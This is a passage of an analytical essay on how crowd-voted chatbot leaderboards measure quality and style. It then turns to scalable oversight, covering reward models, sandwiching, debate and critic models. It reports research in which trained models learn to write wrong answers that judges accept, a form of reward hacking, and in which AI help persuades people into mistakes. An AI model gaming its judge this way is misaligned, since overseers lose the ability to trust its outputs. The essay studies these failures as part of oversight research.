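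These results give rough values of c. If people who detect nothing choose each option half the time, the share of right choices is c + (1 − c)/2, so c is twice that share minus 1. This calculation is illustrative and assumes the outside standard is always right.

| Judges | Compared with | Right or in agreement | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters, one model much stronger (Chiang and colleagues) | Graduate students | 73–83% | 46–66% |
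| Voters on web-search answers (Miroyan and colleagues) | Three experts | 68% | 36% |
| People with source material (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*) | Automatic correctness score | 72% | 44% |
| Programmers before RLHF (Wen and colleagues) | Full set of tests | 69% | 37% |
| Programmers after RLHF (Wen and colleagues) | Full set of tests | 54% | 9% |

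The samples are small. With 57 decided pairs, for example, the true rate behind the 72% could be anywhere from 59% to 82%. In the reading task, evaluators were right 51.8% of the time after the training on Arena votes, which implies a c of about 4%. After the training on judgements of arguments, they were right only 41.5% of the time. This would make c negative, because the model's arguments pulled evaluators towards the wrong answer, so they were not guessing evenly.

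People may also notice a problem without changing their verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct assessment 77% of the time. But they revised their own ratings about as often after seeing an error (21%) as after seeing a correct assessment (17%).

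c is probably highest where the voter is the authority, as with a joke or a message to a friend, and where the voter can see on the screen whether the result works. It should also be fairly high for explicit instructions, since anyone can check whether a poem has the 14 lines they asked for. For a short calculation or a well-known fact, c depends largely on whether the voter checks the answer. It is likely to be lowest for long proofs, security flaws, and medical or legal advice to people without training. In Arena's fact-check, legal and government questions had the lowest share of true claims, so voters may be least able to catch errors in one of the areas where models make the most.

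This ordering is an inference from how easy the tasks are to check. No published study reports c in any subject for the models that led Arena in November 2026. The direct measurements come from much weaker models, and c could be higher or lower for the leading ones. The strongest models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the rest may be harder to find, but these models may also explain their answers in ways that make checking easier.

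The missing experiment would show ordinary voters answers from two leading models to prompts on which exactly one model is right, and measure how often voters choose the correct answer in each subject area. The result would affect how to interpret the tie between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. If voters chose correctly 90% of the time, the newer model would be unlikely to be right much more often on the prompts people type, unless its style was losing it votes. If they chose correctly 55% of the time, it could be right far more often with little effect on the ratings.

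## Style as what decides when quality does not

Voters often pick a winner between two answers that seem equally good. If many of them share a preference, such as for long answers, these choices can move a model up or down the ranking.

The problem became hard to ignore in the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger models, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many of their users expected. Interconnects' newsletter essay *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argues that people had mistaken the leaderboard for a ranking of which models can do the hardest things, and that rank correlated mostly with certain stylistic habits and a willingness to do what users ask.

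### What counts as style

A feature of an answer is style if an editor could change it without changing the content. Headings and bold type are style by this definition, and warmth usually is too. An editor can delete "I'm sorry you're dealing with this" from an answer about a broken boiler without affecting the repair instructions.

Flattery is only partly a matter of style. "What a great question!" is style, but "your business plan is excellent" is a claim about the plan, which is false if the plan is bad. Hedging is similar. Ending every answer with "I may be mistaken" is a stylistic habit, but "the rash is probably harmless" and "the rash is harmless" give the reader different information.

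Length is the hardest aspect of style to separate from content. An editor can often cut a 400-word answer to 250 words by removing repetition, but cutting it to 100 may remove a warning or a step in the argument. A word count doesn't show whether a cut removed repetition or content.

A refusal to explain something differs in content from an explanation, so refusing is not a matter of style. The willingness to comply that Interconnects describes therefore influences votes separately from both style and capability.

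The test also does not separate style from quality. Suppose two models both tell a parent that the right dose of paracetamol syrup is 3.6 millilitres, but one gives the figure in the first line and the other gives it at the end of a page about fever. An editor could turn either answer into the other by moving a sentence, so the difference is style. But the first answer is more useful to a parent who needs the dose quickly, and a fully informed judge would prefer it, so voters who choose by style sometimes choose the better answer.

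### How Arena corrects for style

*Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group then running Arena, introduced a correction called style control. For each vote, style control measures how the two answers differ in length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

It uses relative differences, dividing the difference by the sum:

(feature of A − feature of B)/(feature of A + feature of B)

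Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The difference is 20 tokens in both cases, but a reader would notice it only in the second.

LMSYS then rescales each feature so that their effects can be compared, and adds all four to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

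The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each β is a model's strength, and multiplying it by about 174 gives the model's rating. Each z is a rescaled style difference, and each γ is the weight voters in general give it. The fit estimates all the βs and γs together, but the published ratings use only the βs.

This can work because a model's answers are longer than the same rival's on some prompts and shorter on others. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the fit attributes those extra wins to length.

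Suppose model A wins 60% of decisive votes against model B, and its answers are one unit longer than B's. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.405. LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length, and subtracting it leaves 0.156 for the models themselves, or a win rate of 53.9%. A's lead falls from 70 rating points to 27.

The size of one unit depends on the rescaling. Usually one unit is one standard deviation. With that scaling, if the standard deviation of the relative length difference is 0.3 (a figure assumed here for illustration), one unit corresponds to a 650-word answer compared with a 350-word one.

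LMSYS also fitted the model with length alone and with formatting alone:

| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with formatting only | Weight with length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length affects votes far more than formatting does. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one unit longer wins 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. One extra unit of every kind of formatting adds 13 points in total. The formatting weights are about three times as large when length is left out of the analysis, because long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so the weights also reflect the effect of length.

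A 43-point advantage would have looked modest on the 2024 board, but only 26 points separate the first model from the tenth on the text board of November 2026. Suppose quality decides 8% of the votes between two leading models, and the weaker one writes answers that are one unit longer. If length decides the remaining votes at the 2024 rate, the stronger model wins 44% of those votes and 48% overall. Without a correction for length, it would rank below the weaker model.

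### Which models moved

Correcting for style changed the order considerably in August 2024. These are some of the largest changes in overall rank, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose low position had surprised people:

| Model | Uncorrected | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
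| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 preview) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell 12 places, the most of any model in the list. The first three places barely changed, and ChatGPT-4o stayed first under every version of the correction. Models with similar ratings share ranks, so a few points can move a model several places.

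LMSYS describes the effects of formatting as secondary, which is true of the average vote but not of every model. Claude 3 Opus rose 2 places when LMSYS corrected for length alone and 8 places when it corrected for formatting alone, so it seems to have lost votes mainly because its answers were plainly formatted.

On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to share first place, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. These changes match the models' reputations among people who used them for work, which is encouraging but not independent proof. A correction that favours plain writing will help models with plain answers whether or not they are more capable.

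### Tone and emojis

In April 2025 the team extended the correction to tone, having noticed that newer models wrote more emotionally than older ones. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, counted emojis and had a Gemini model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They reported how often each tone beat the others, and also the weight of each tone in a fit that included length and formatting:

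| Tone | Win rate against neutral answers | Weight in the full fit |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7% | +0.029 |
| Positive | 58.6% | +0.015 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 |
| Negative | 36.1% | −0.043 |
| Very negative | 54.0% | −0.003 |

The high win rates of cheerful answers may overstate the effect of cheerfulness because they compare answers from different models. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, cheerful answers will win partly because better models wrote them. Longer answers may also be more cheerful. When Chen and colleagues left length and formatting out of the fit, the weight of a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so some of its apparent appeal comes from those features. Length had a weight of 0.238 in the full fit, far above that of any tone.

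Emojis had a weight of −0.004, practically zero, which gives little support to Goedecke's complaint that voters reward them. It doesn't quite refute the complaint, because an answer full of emojis is more likely to be labelled very positive, and any effect of the emojis is then counted as an effect of tone.

Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that some users ask to be insulted for fun and then prefer the harsher answer.

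The sample answers that LMArena printed with these results suggest that the measured effect of tone may partly reflect correctness. In the negative example, the chatbot complains that the user has stated something obvious, then answers a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each, by saying that she has seven sisters, when she has one. In the neutral example, the chatbot fails to write a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. In the very negative example, it bluntly and correctly tells a user that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge. If voters rejected the first two answers and approved of the third because of their content, the analysis would still have counted their votes as reactions to tone. Three examples can't show how common this is.

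The corrected ranking began as an alternative to the main one, and the two were still separate in April 2025, when Chen and colleagues compared them. The corrected ranking was evidently the default by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that its search board would be an exception and use ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings. The switch probably happened between April and mid-July, because Arena's changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for it.

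### What the correction misses and what it wrongly removes

Style control removes only the effects of the features it measures. If a confident tone, a well-chosen example or a pleasant opening sentence wins votes, its effect stays in the rating. Paid raters in an earlier experiment missed more errors in assertive texts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival voting platform, also finds strong preferences for length and formatting. Scale AI corrects for loading time too, which LMSYS does not. People may well prefer a faster model, even though loading time isn't part of the answer.

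Adjusting ratings for some features of style may also push companies towards others. If extra length no longer raises a model's rating, a company that wants more votes has a reason to make its model more charming instead.

The correction can also remove too much. If numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, they make the answer more useful, but the correction attributes the votes they win to formatting and removes their effect from the rating. The uncorrected rating may therefore be the better guide for someone choosing a chatbot to use every day. LMSYS accepts that style is a real part of what people prefer, and presents the correction as a way to separate the influence of style from that of content.

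Separating style from quality is difficult because better answers are often longer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Comparing a model's longer answers with its own shorter ones doesn't solve this. On prompts where the model included an important exception, its answer was longer and deserved to win, but the statistical fit still attributes the win to length.

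A small error here would matter at the top of the current board. Suppose the true effect of length is 0.20 and the remaining 0.05 of the measured weight comes from better content. A model whose answers are one unit longer than its rival's would then lose about 9 points that it had earned, which is more than the 7 points by which Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon.

The same feature can also affect votes differently on different tasks. Arena left the search board uncorrected because it had noticed that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Using a single weight for length means applying the same correction to an answer about the capital of France, where extra length is padding, and to an answer about inheritance law, where it may be necessary.

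Researchers could measure how much of the length effect is style by writing a longer version of an answer with the same content and randomly assigning which version voters see. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Researchers would still have to judge whether voters preferred the longer version for a good reason, such as being easier to follow.

### Llama 4 Maverick

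In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and entered a version it labelled "experimental" on the leaderboard. That version came second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Despite the label, many people assumed it was the model they could download. When they tried the public version, they found it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had been winning votes.

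LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons so people could judge for themselves. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A company can customise a model for voters more easily if it can try many versions in private, and Meta tested at least 27 before the release, according to The Decoder.

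LMArena then ranked the public version, and Goedecke reports that it came 32nd. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models after benchmark controversy* that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were all months old.

Style is the most likely explanation for most of the difference. The two versions shared a name and presumably most of their training, and the change users noticed was in manner. Chen and colleagues also found that the experimental version fell in the ranking when they corrected for style, emojis and tone. But the comparison doesn't isolate style, because Meta may also have improved the content of the experimental version's chat answers, and nobody took one version's answers and changed only the style.

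LMArena afterwards tightened its rules, and the policy it published in September allows only publicly available models on the leaderboard (LMArena, 2025). If a model collected its votes before release, LMArena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company can therefore no longer earn a rank with one model and release another. It can still release a model tuned to please voters, and that model's rank would then be a valid measure of preference.

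### Models that copied a style without the ability

An older experiment separates style from capability more cleanly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated these models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, and the researchers were also impressed at first.

They then gave the models tests with checkable answers and found that training had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT without becoming as accurate, and the raters had mostly missed the difference. The researchers could test the same models before and after training, so they knew that the higher ratings did not come from a general gain in ability, a check that is missing in the Llama 4 case.

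In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji wrote answers with deliberate flaws. Their evaluators, who included crowdworkers, experts and AI models, rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Both studies concern models that are now old. The small models of 2023 made many errors that a careful rater could have caught, so the raters may have been hasty rather than unable to judge. The leading models of 2026 are also all fluent, so none gains an advantage just by sounding like a competent chatbot.

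### Whether style decides more votes than it used to

Critics of crowd voting often assume that style matters more now that the leading models are closer in quality, even if voters' tastes haven't changed.

The rating formula already implies that style affects win rates more when two models are close in quality. Between two equal models, one unit of extra length raises a model's win rate from 50% to 56%. If the model would win 90% of the votes anyway, the same extra length raises its win rate only to 92%. Style therefore changes about three times as many results between equal models, although its weight in the formula is the same.

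If the critics are right that voters increasingly detect no difference in quality, the weight on style should also rise. Suppose quality decides 40% of the votes between two models and the rest would split evenly, except that a stylistic advantage wins the stronger model an extra 1% of them. That adds 0.6 percentage points to a win rate of 70%. If quality decides only 8% of the votes, the same advantage adds 0.92 points to a win rate of 54%. The second effect is about 30% larger in the log-odds that Arena's fit uses.

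The published weights show no such rise. The weight for length was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, and the three formatting weights together fell from 0.074 to 0.063. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyses votes from April to July 2025, also describes the style weights as fairly stable. One might have expected some increase, because the gap between first and tenth place had roughly halved in the year to early 2025.

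This is weak evidence against drift, mainly because the weights come from votes on all the models, while the claim is about the strongest. The April 2025 fit also included tone and emojis, which may account for some of the effect previously attributed to length. If the weights are per standard deviation, they would fall as models' answers became more similar in length, even if voters liked long answers as much as ever. The mix of prompts was also changing, with more coding and hard prompts and less creative writing.

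A better test would compare different pairs of models within the same data. LMArena released about 140,000 of these votes with the length and formatting of each answer, so researchers can fit the style weights separately for closely matched and badly matched models. But two weak models can have equal ratings and still make obvious mistakes on different prompts, so voters can often judge them on quality. It would therefore be more useful to compare close pairs at the top of the leaderboard with close pairs near the bottom.

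Such a test would not need a very large number of votes. The standard error of a style weight is roughly 2/√n for n votes between similar models, or 0.02 for 10,000 votes. A 30% rise in the length weight would be about 0.07, which is two and a half standard errors of the difference between two groups of 10,000 votes each. The released votes date from 2025, so they cannot show whether style matters more for Gemini 4 Carbon and its rivals. The growing role of style for those models is an inference from how close their ratings are, and the published weights do not demonstrate it.

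Some evidence also suggests that style has not been the main thing users respond to. In a draft paper, Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, models the votes as choices between products that differ in several ways, and estimates how much users have gained overall as models improved. He estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain, and for 71% in coding. But style could still decide most votes between two models that are about equally intelligent, even if intelligence accounts for most of the overall gain.

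## The same limit in the supervision of AI systems

AI companies also train their models on human preferences, so the people who rate answers for training have the same difficulty as Arena's voters. If they can't tell which of two answers is right, the model learns to give whichever answer they approve of. AI safety researchers treat this as part of a larger problem called scalable oversight, which is how people, or weaker AI systems, can reliably judge the work of a more capable system.

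The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, who were mainly concerned that people lack the time to supervise closely. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants an office that would still please them after hours of close inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so developers use quicker checks, such as whether the owner looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under a rug scores well on both. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few thorough inspections with many quick checks, and learning when the quick checks are reliable.

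Later work adds that supervisors may lack the ability to judge a system's output. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". More time to check the output is little help if supervisors can't recognise its faults.

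### How preferences become a reward

RLHF, the training method that Wen and colleagues tested, starts with something very like an Arena vote, in which a rater picks one of two answers. The automatic scorer that learns to imitate these choices is called a reward model. It computes a score r for each answer, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

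This is Arena's Bradley–Terry formula in different units. Arena fits one number per model, while a reward model scores each answer from its text, including answers no person has read. If raters like long answers, the reward model gives long answers higher scores, and training then makes the chatbot's answers longer.

A model can raise its approval by being right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval of 75%. If the model improves until it is right 75% of the time, approval rises to 77.5%. If it is still right only 70% of the time but words its mistakes so well that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 81%. Wen and colleagues' models seem to have changed mostly in the second way.

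Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed the process step by step at Google DeepMind. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces human raters. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions without seeing the official answers. The model's reward rose throughout training, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Developers without an answer key would not know to stop at the peak, because they would see only the rising reward.

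Researchers call this reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* relates one form of it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an office robot that uses more bleach is probably cleaning more. But if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

### Ordering two models and catching one error

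A leaderboard can rank models correctly even when its raters are poor judges. If the same raters, who approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, judge two models that are right 80% and 75% of the time, they will approve 80% of the better model's answers and 77.5% of the other's. This gap is half the true difference in accuracy, but with enough ratings the order is correct. The raters are less reliable for checking the better model's work, because one in ten of the answers they approve is wrong.

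Rare errors make the contrast sharper. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one leaves a dangerous security hole in 1 of every 10,000 programs, and voters notice it every time. That model loses every vote on those programs instead of half of them, so its win rate falls from 50% to 49.995%. By Lee's formula, Arena would need about a billion decisive votes to detect this. For someone buying software to run a power station, the security hole could matter more than everything else the leaderboard measures.

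Supervisors also often have only one output to judge, so they see no conflicting answer that might make them suspect a wrong dose of paracetamol. Comparing outputs doesn't always expose an error either. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments that were identical except for one planted flaw, and the models missed the flaw in many pairs. The paper calls these results optimistic estimates for real research, where several weaknesses can interact and reviewers have no matching proposal to help them notice the problems.

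Another difference is that training puts more pressure on a model to please the judge. Each version that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4 gave the company one chance to find a style that voters liked. A training run scores batch after batch of answers and adjusts the model each time, so it can find weaknesses in the judge that nobody at the company knows about. The two pressures combine when developers train on Arena's votes, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reading models.

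The earlier findings about crowd votes therefore apply to supervision unevenly:

| Finding about crowd votes | Effect on a leaderboard | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges miss many errors | Gaps between models shrink | Errors get through, and training may reward them |
| Judges share a taste for length or confidence | Closely matched models can change places | Training pushes the model towards that taste |
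| Some judges are careless | More votes compensate | More ratings help in training, but one careless check can miss a dangerous output |
| Most prompts are saturated | The top ratings bunch together | Less important, because supervisors can choose harder tasks |
| Two leading models tie | Voters have no overall preference | No evidence about how many of either model's errors a supervisor would catch |

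Supervisors also have some advantages over voters. A company can pay specialists, give them a week, run the program on thousands of inputs and record the model's reasoning. More information doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. AI judges that could read the reasoning of the first reasoning models still badly underestimated those models. Even so, neither a tie nor a correct ranking on Arena's text board would be good evidence of whether supervision works.

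### Sandwiching

Methods for supervising superhuman systems are hard to test before such systems exist, and it is even harder to know whether the supervisor was right. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get good work out of the model, or judge its work, without the experts' help. The experts then assess the result. For the paracetamol question, parents would work with the model and pharmacists would check the doses afterwards.

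The parents stand in for humanity in a future where nobody is more expert than the model. Pharmacists exist today, so researchers can check whether the method worked. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close the outcome under non-expert supervision comes to that under expert supervision.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, in which people answered difficult questions after chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without help. This was encouraging because plain chat is about the simplest method available. However, nobody had trained the assistant to persuade these particular people.

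The same design would suit a crowd leaderboard. Researchers could take prompts from Arena and answers from two leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which tie on the text board. One group of ordinary users would vote as they do now. Another would vote with help, perhaps a critique of each answer or relevant sources. Experts with plenty of time would judge the same pairs without seeing the votes. Comparing each group's choices with the experts' would show how often voters miss a real difference and how much the help reduces those misses.

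If help raised the share of correct choices from 55% to 65%, detecting the change nine times out of ten would take only about 500 decisive votes in each group. The main expense would be the experts, who would need 250 hours for 500 pairs at half an hour each.

If the experts also split evenly between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, the tie would be a fair result for these prompts. If they clearly preferred one model and unaided voters didn't, the voters would be missing something. Help might move voters further from the experts, which would mean it had persuaded them without informing them. The helper should come from a different company than the models under test, since AI judges are known to favour their own writing. The design depends on experts who can tell which answer is better, so it can't settle disputes over work that no expert can judge.

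### Letting two models argue

On Arena, each model answers without seeing the other's answer. The model that wrote the short, correct proof about prime numbers therefore cannot rebut the page-long wrong one. If it could reply, giving the two factors of 30,031 would be enough to refute that proof.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks one. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, with no opponent to object.

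The best-known positive result is from 2024. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges difficult questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each question had two possible answers:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
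|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

The judges did not have the text but could understand a passage once they saw it, so debate may have helped mainly by showing them the relevant passages. By contrast, an Arena voter looking at a six-page proof can see every line but does not know which one is wrong.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore included tasks on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. The study used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

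Khan and colleagues came closest to ranking models with a weak judge's help. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimisation, and rated them from the judge's verdicts alone, using the same formula as Arena. When two copies of a higher-rated debater argued against each other, the judge was more often right. In this setting, a ranking based on persuasion gave some indication of how useful the models were. But it ranked them only as debaters, and a model that is good at helping a judge find the truth may not be the best at solving the problem itself.

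### A critic for a single answer

Full debates are slow, and a written critique may provide most of the benefit. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

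The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Teams of people and critics caught about as many real bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, repeated the idea with newer models. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so there was no hidden text to quote. The gains below are over a version without the critic, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

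| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

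In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking itself when it had a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the successes are stronger evidence than Khan and colleagues' experiment that help can improve a judge who already has all the information.

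One critique from a separate copy of the model produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the method could help people who have little time. But these problems have exact answers, and a critic can prove a solution wrong with a single failing input. It is an open question whether critiques help as much with legal advice or a database design.

### Debate with human judges in 2026

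The most recent large test with people had less impressive results than the 88% reported in 2024. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for a series of experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

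The share of people who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The improvement under debate was statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only 92 judges, and a final score of 57.6% with a margin of error of about 10 points isn't clearly better than chance. Some of the rise may also be regression to the mean, because the group began below 50%. A second group, who read debates before discussing them with others, improved from 52% to 63%. This supports a real effect, though the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

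Several things could explain why these judges did so much worse than Khan and colleagues'. The subjects were different, and many participants started out wrong. The debaters also had no story to quote, so the judge had to weigh one plausible claim against another. Debate seems to help most when a debater can point to a fact the judge can check.

Carro and colleagues also tried combining judges' votes, as a leaderboard does. After the debates, majority votes of small groups were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Individuals were already right about 61% of the time, so combining votes made little difference, and discussion didn't help either. The judges' confidence was more useful, since those who rated theirs at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only about a quarter of the total.

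Reading a debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2, appeared to fall from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, and fell from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model. A company that replaces human judges with weaker models to save money can't assume that debate will help those models judge better.

### Help that persuades

An assistant that can explain a subtle error can also talk someone out of a correct opinion. Voters who can't check a proof may not be able to check a critique of it either, so the assistant's help could give them another confidently written text to take on trust.

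Experiments with human fact-checkers give this objection some support. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), human raters and an AI fact-checker checked sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the humans were more accurate, at 71.3% against the AI's 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

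Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of AI help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from sources improved their judgement and brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the assistant's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they accepted its mistakes too readily. Even the search results and quotations stopped helping as people gained practice, so help that works in a short trial may not work for long.

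Overall accuracy can hide this damage. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans. One form of help showed people three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. People recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans without help and 81.2% with it.

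Shi and colleagues did not treat these comparisons between groups as proof of cause and effect. An earlier experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Showing people a model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The opposite pattern would be more useful for supervision, because a human check is valuable mainly when the model is wrong.

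Defenders of debate reply that an opponent limits the harm persuasion can do. Khan and colleagues found some support for this. The judge's accuracy fell as they made consultants more persuasive, but rose as they made debaters more persuasive, because the debater with the true answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues also included models that chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one, but the judge was much better at spotting wrong choices when an opponent was present.

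Having an opponent argue the other side doesn't remove the problem, though. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which the way a side presented its case shifted verdicts towards it by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. An effect this large would be enough to reverse a narrow lead on a leaderboard.

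Training is a harder test of debate than a single conversation is. In the 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% without the later collapse. Accuracy had reached 72.6% in training without a critic and 77.3% in training on the official answers, so adding the critic closed a little under half of the gap.

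This result required a 150-word limit on critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts, as Arena's voters do. A word limit stops the critic from winning through length, but also from properly explaining a complicated error.

### When the student is better than the teacher

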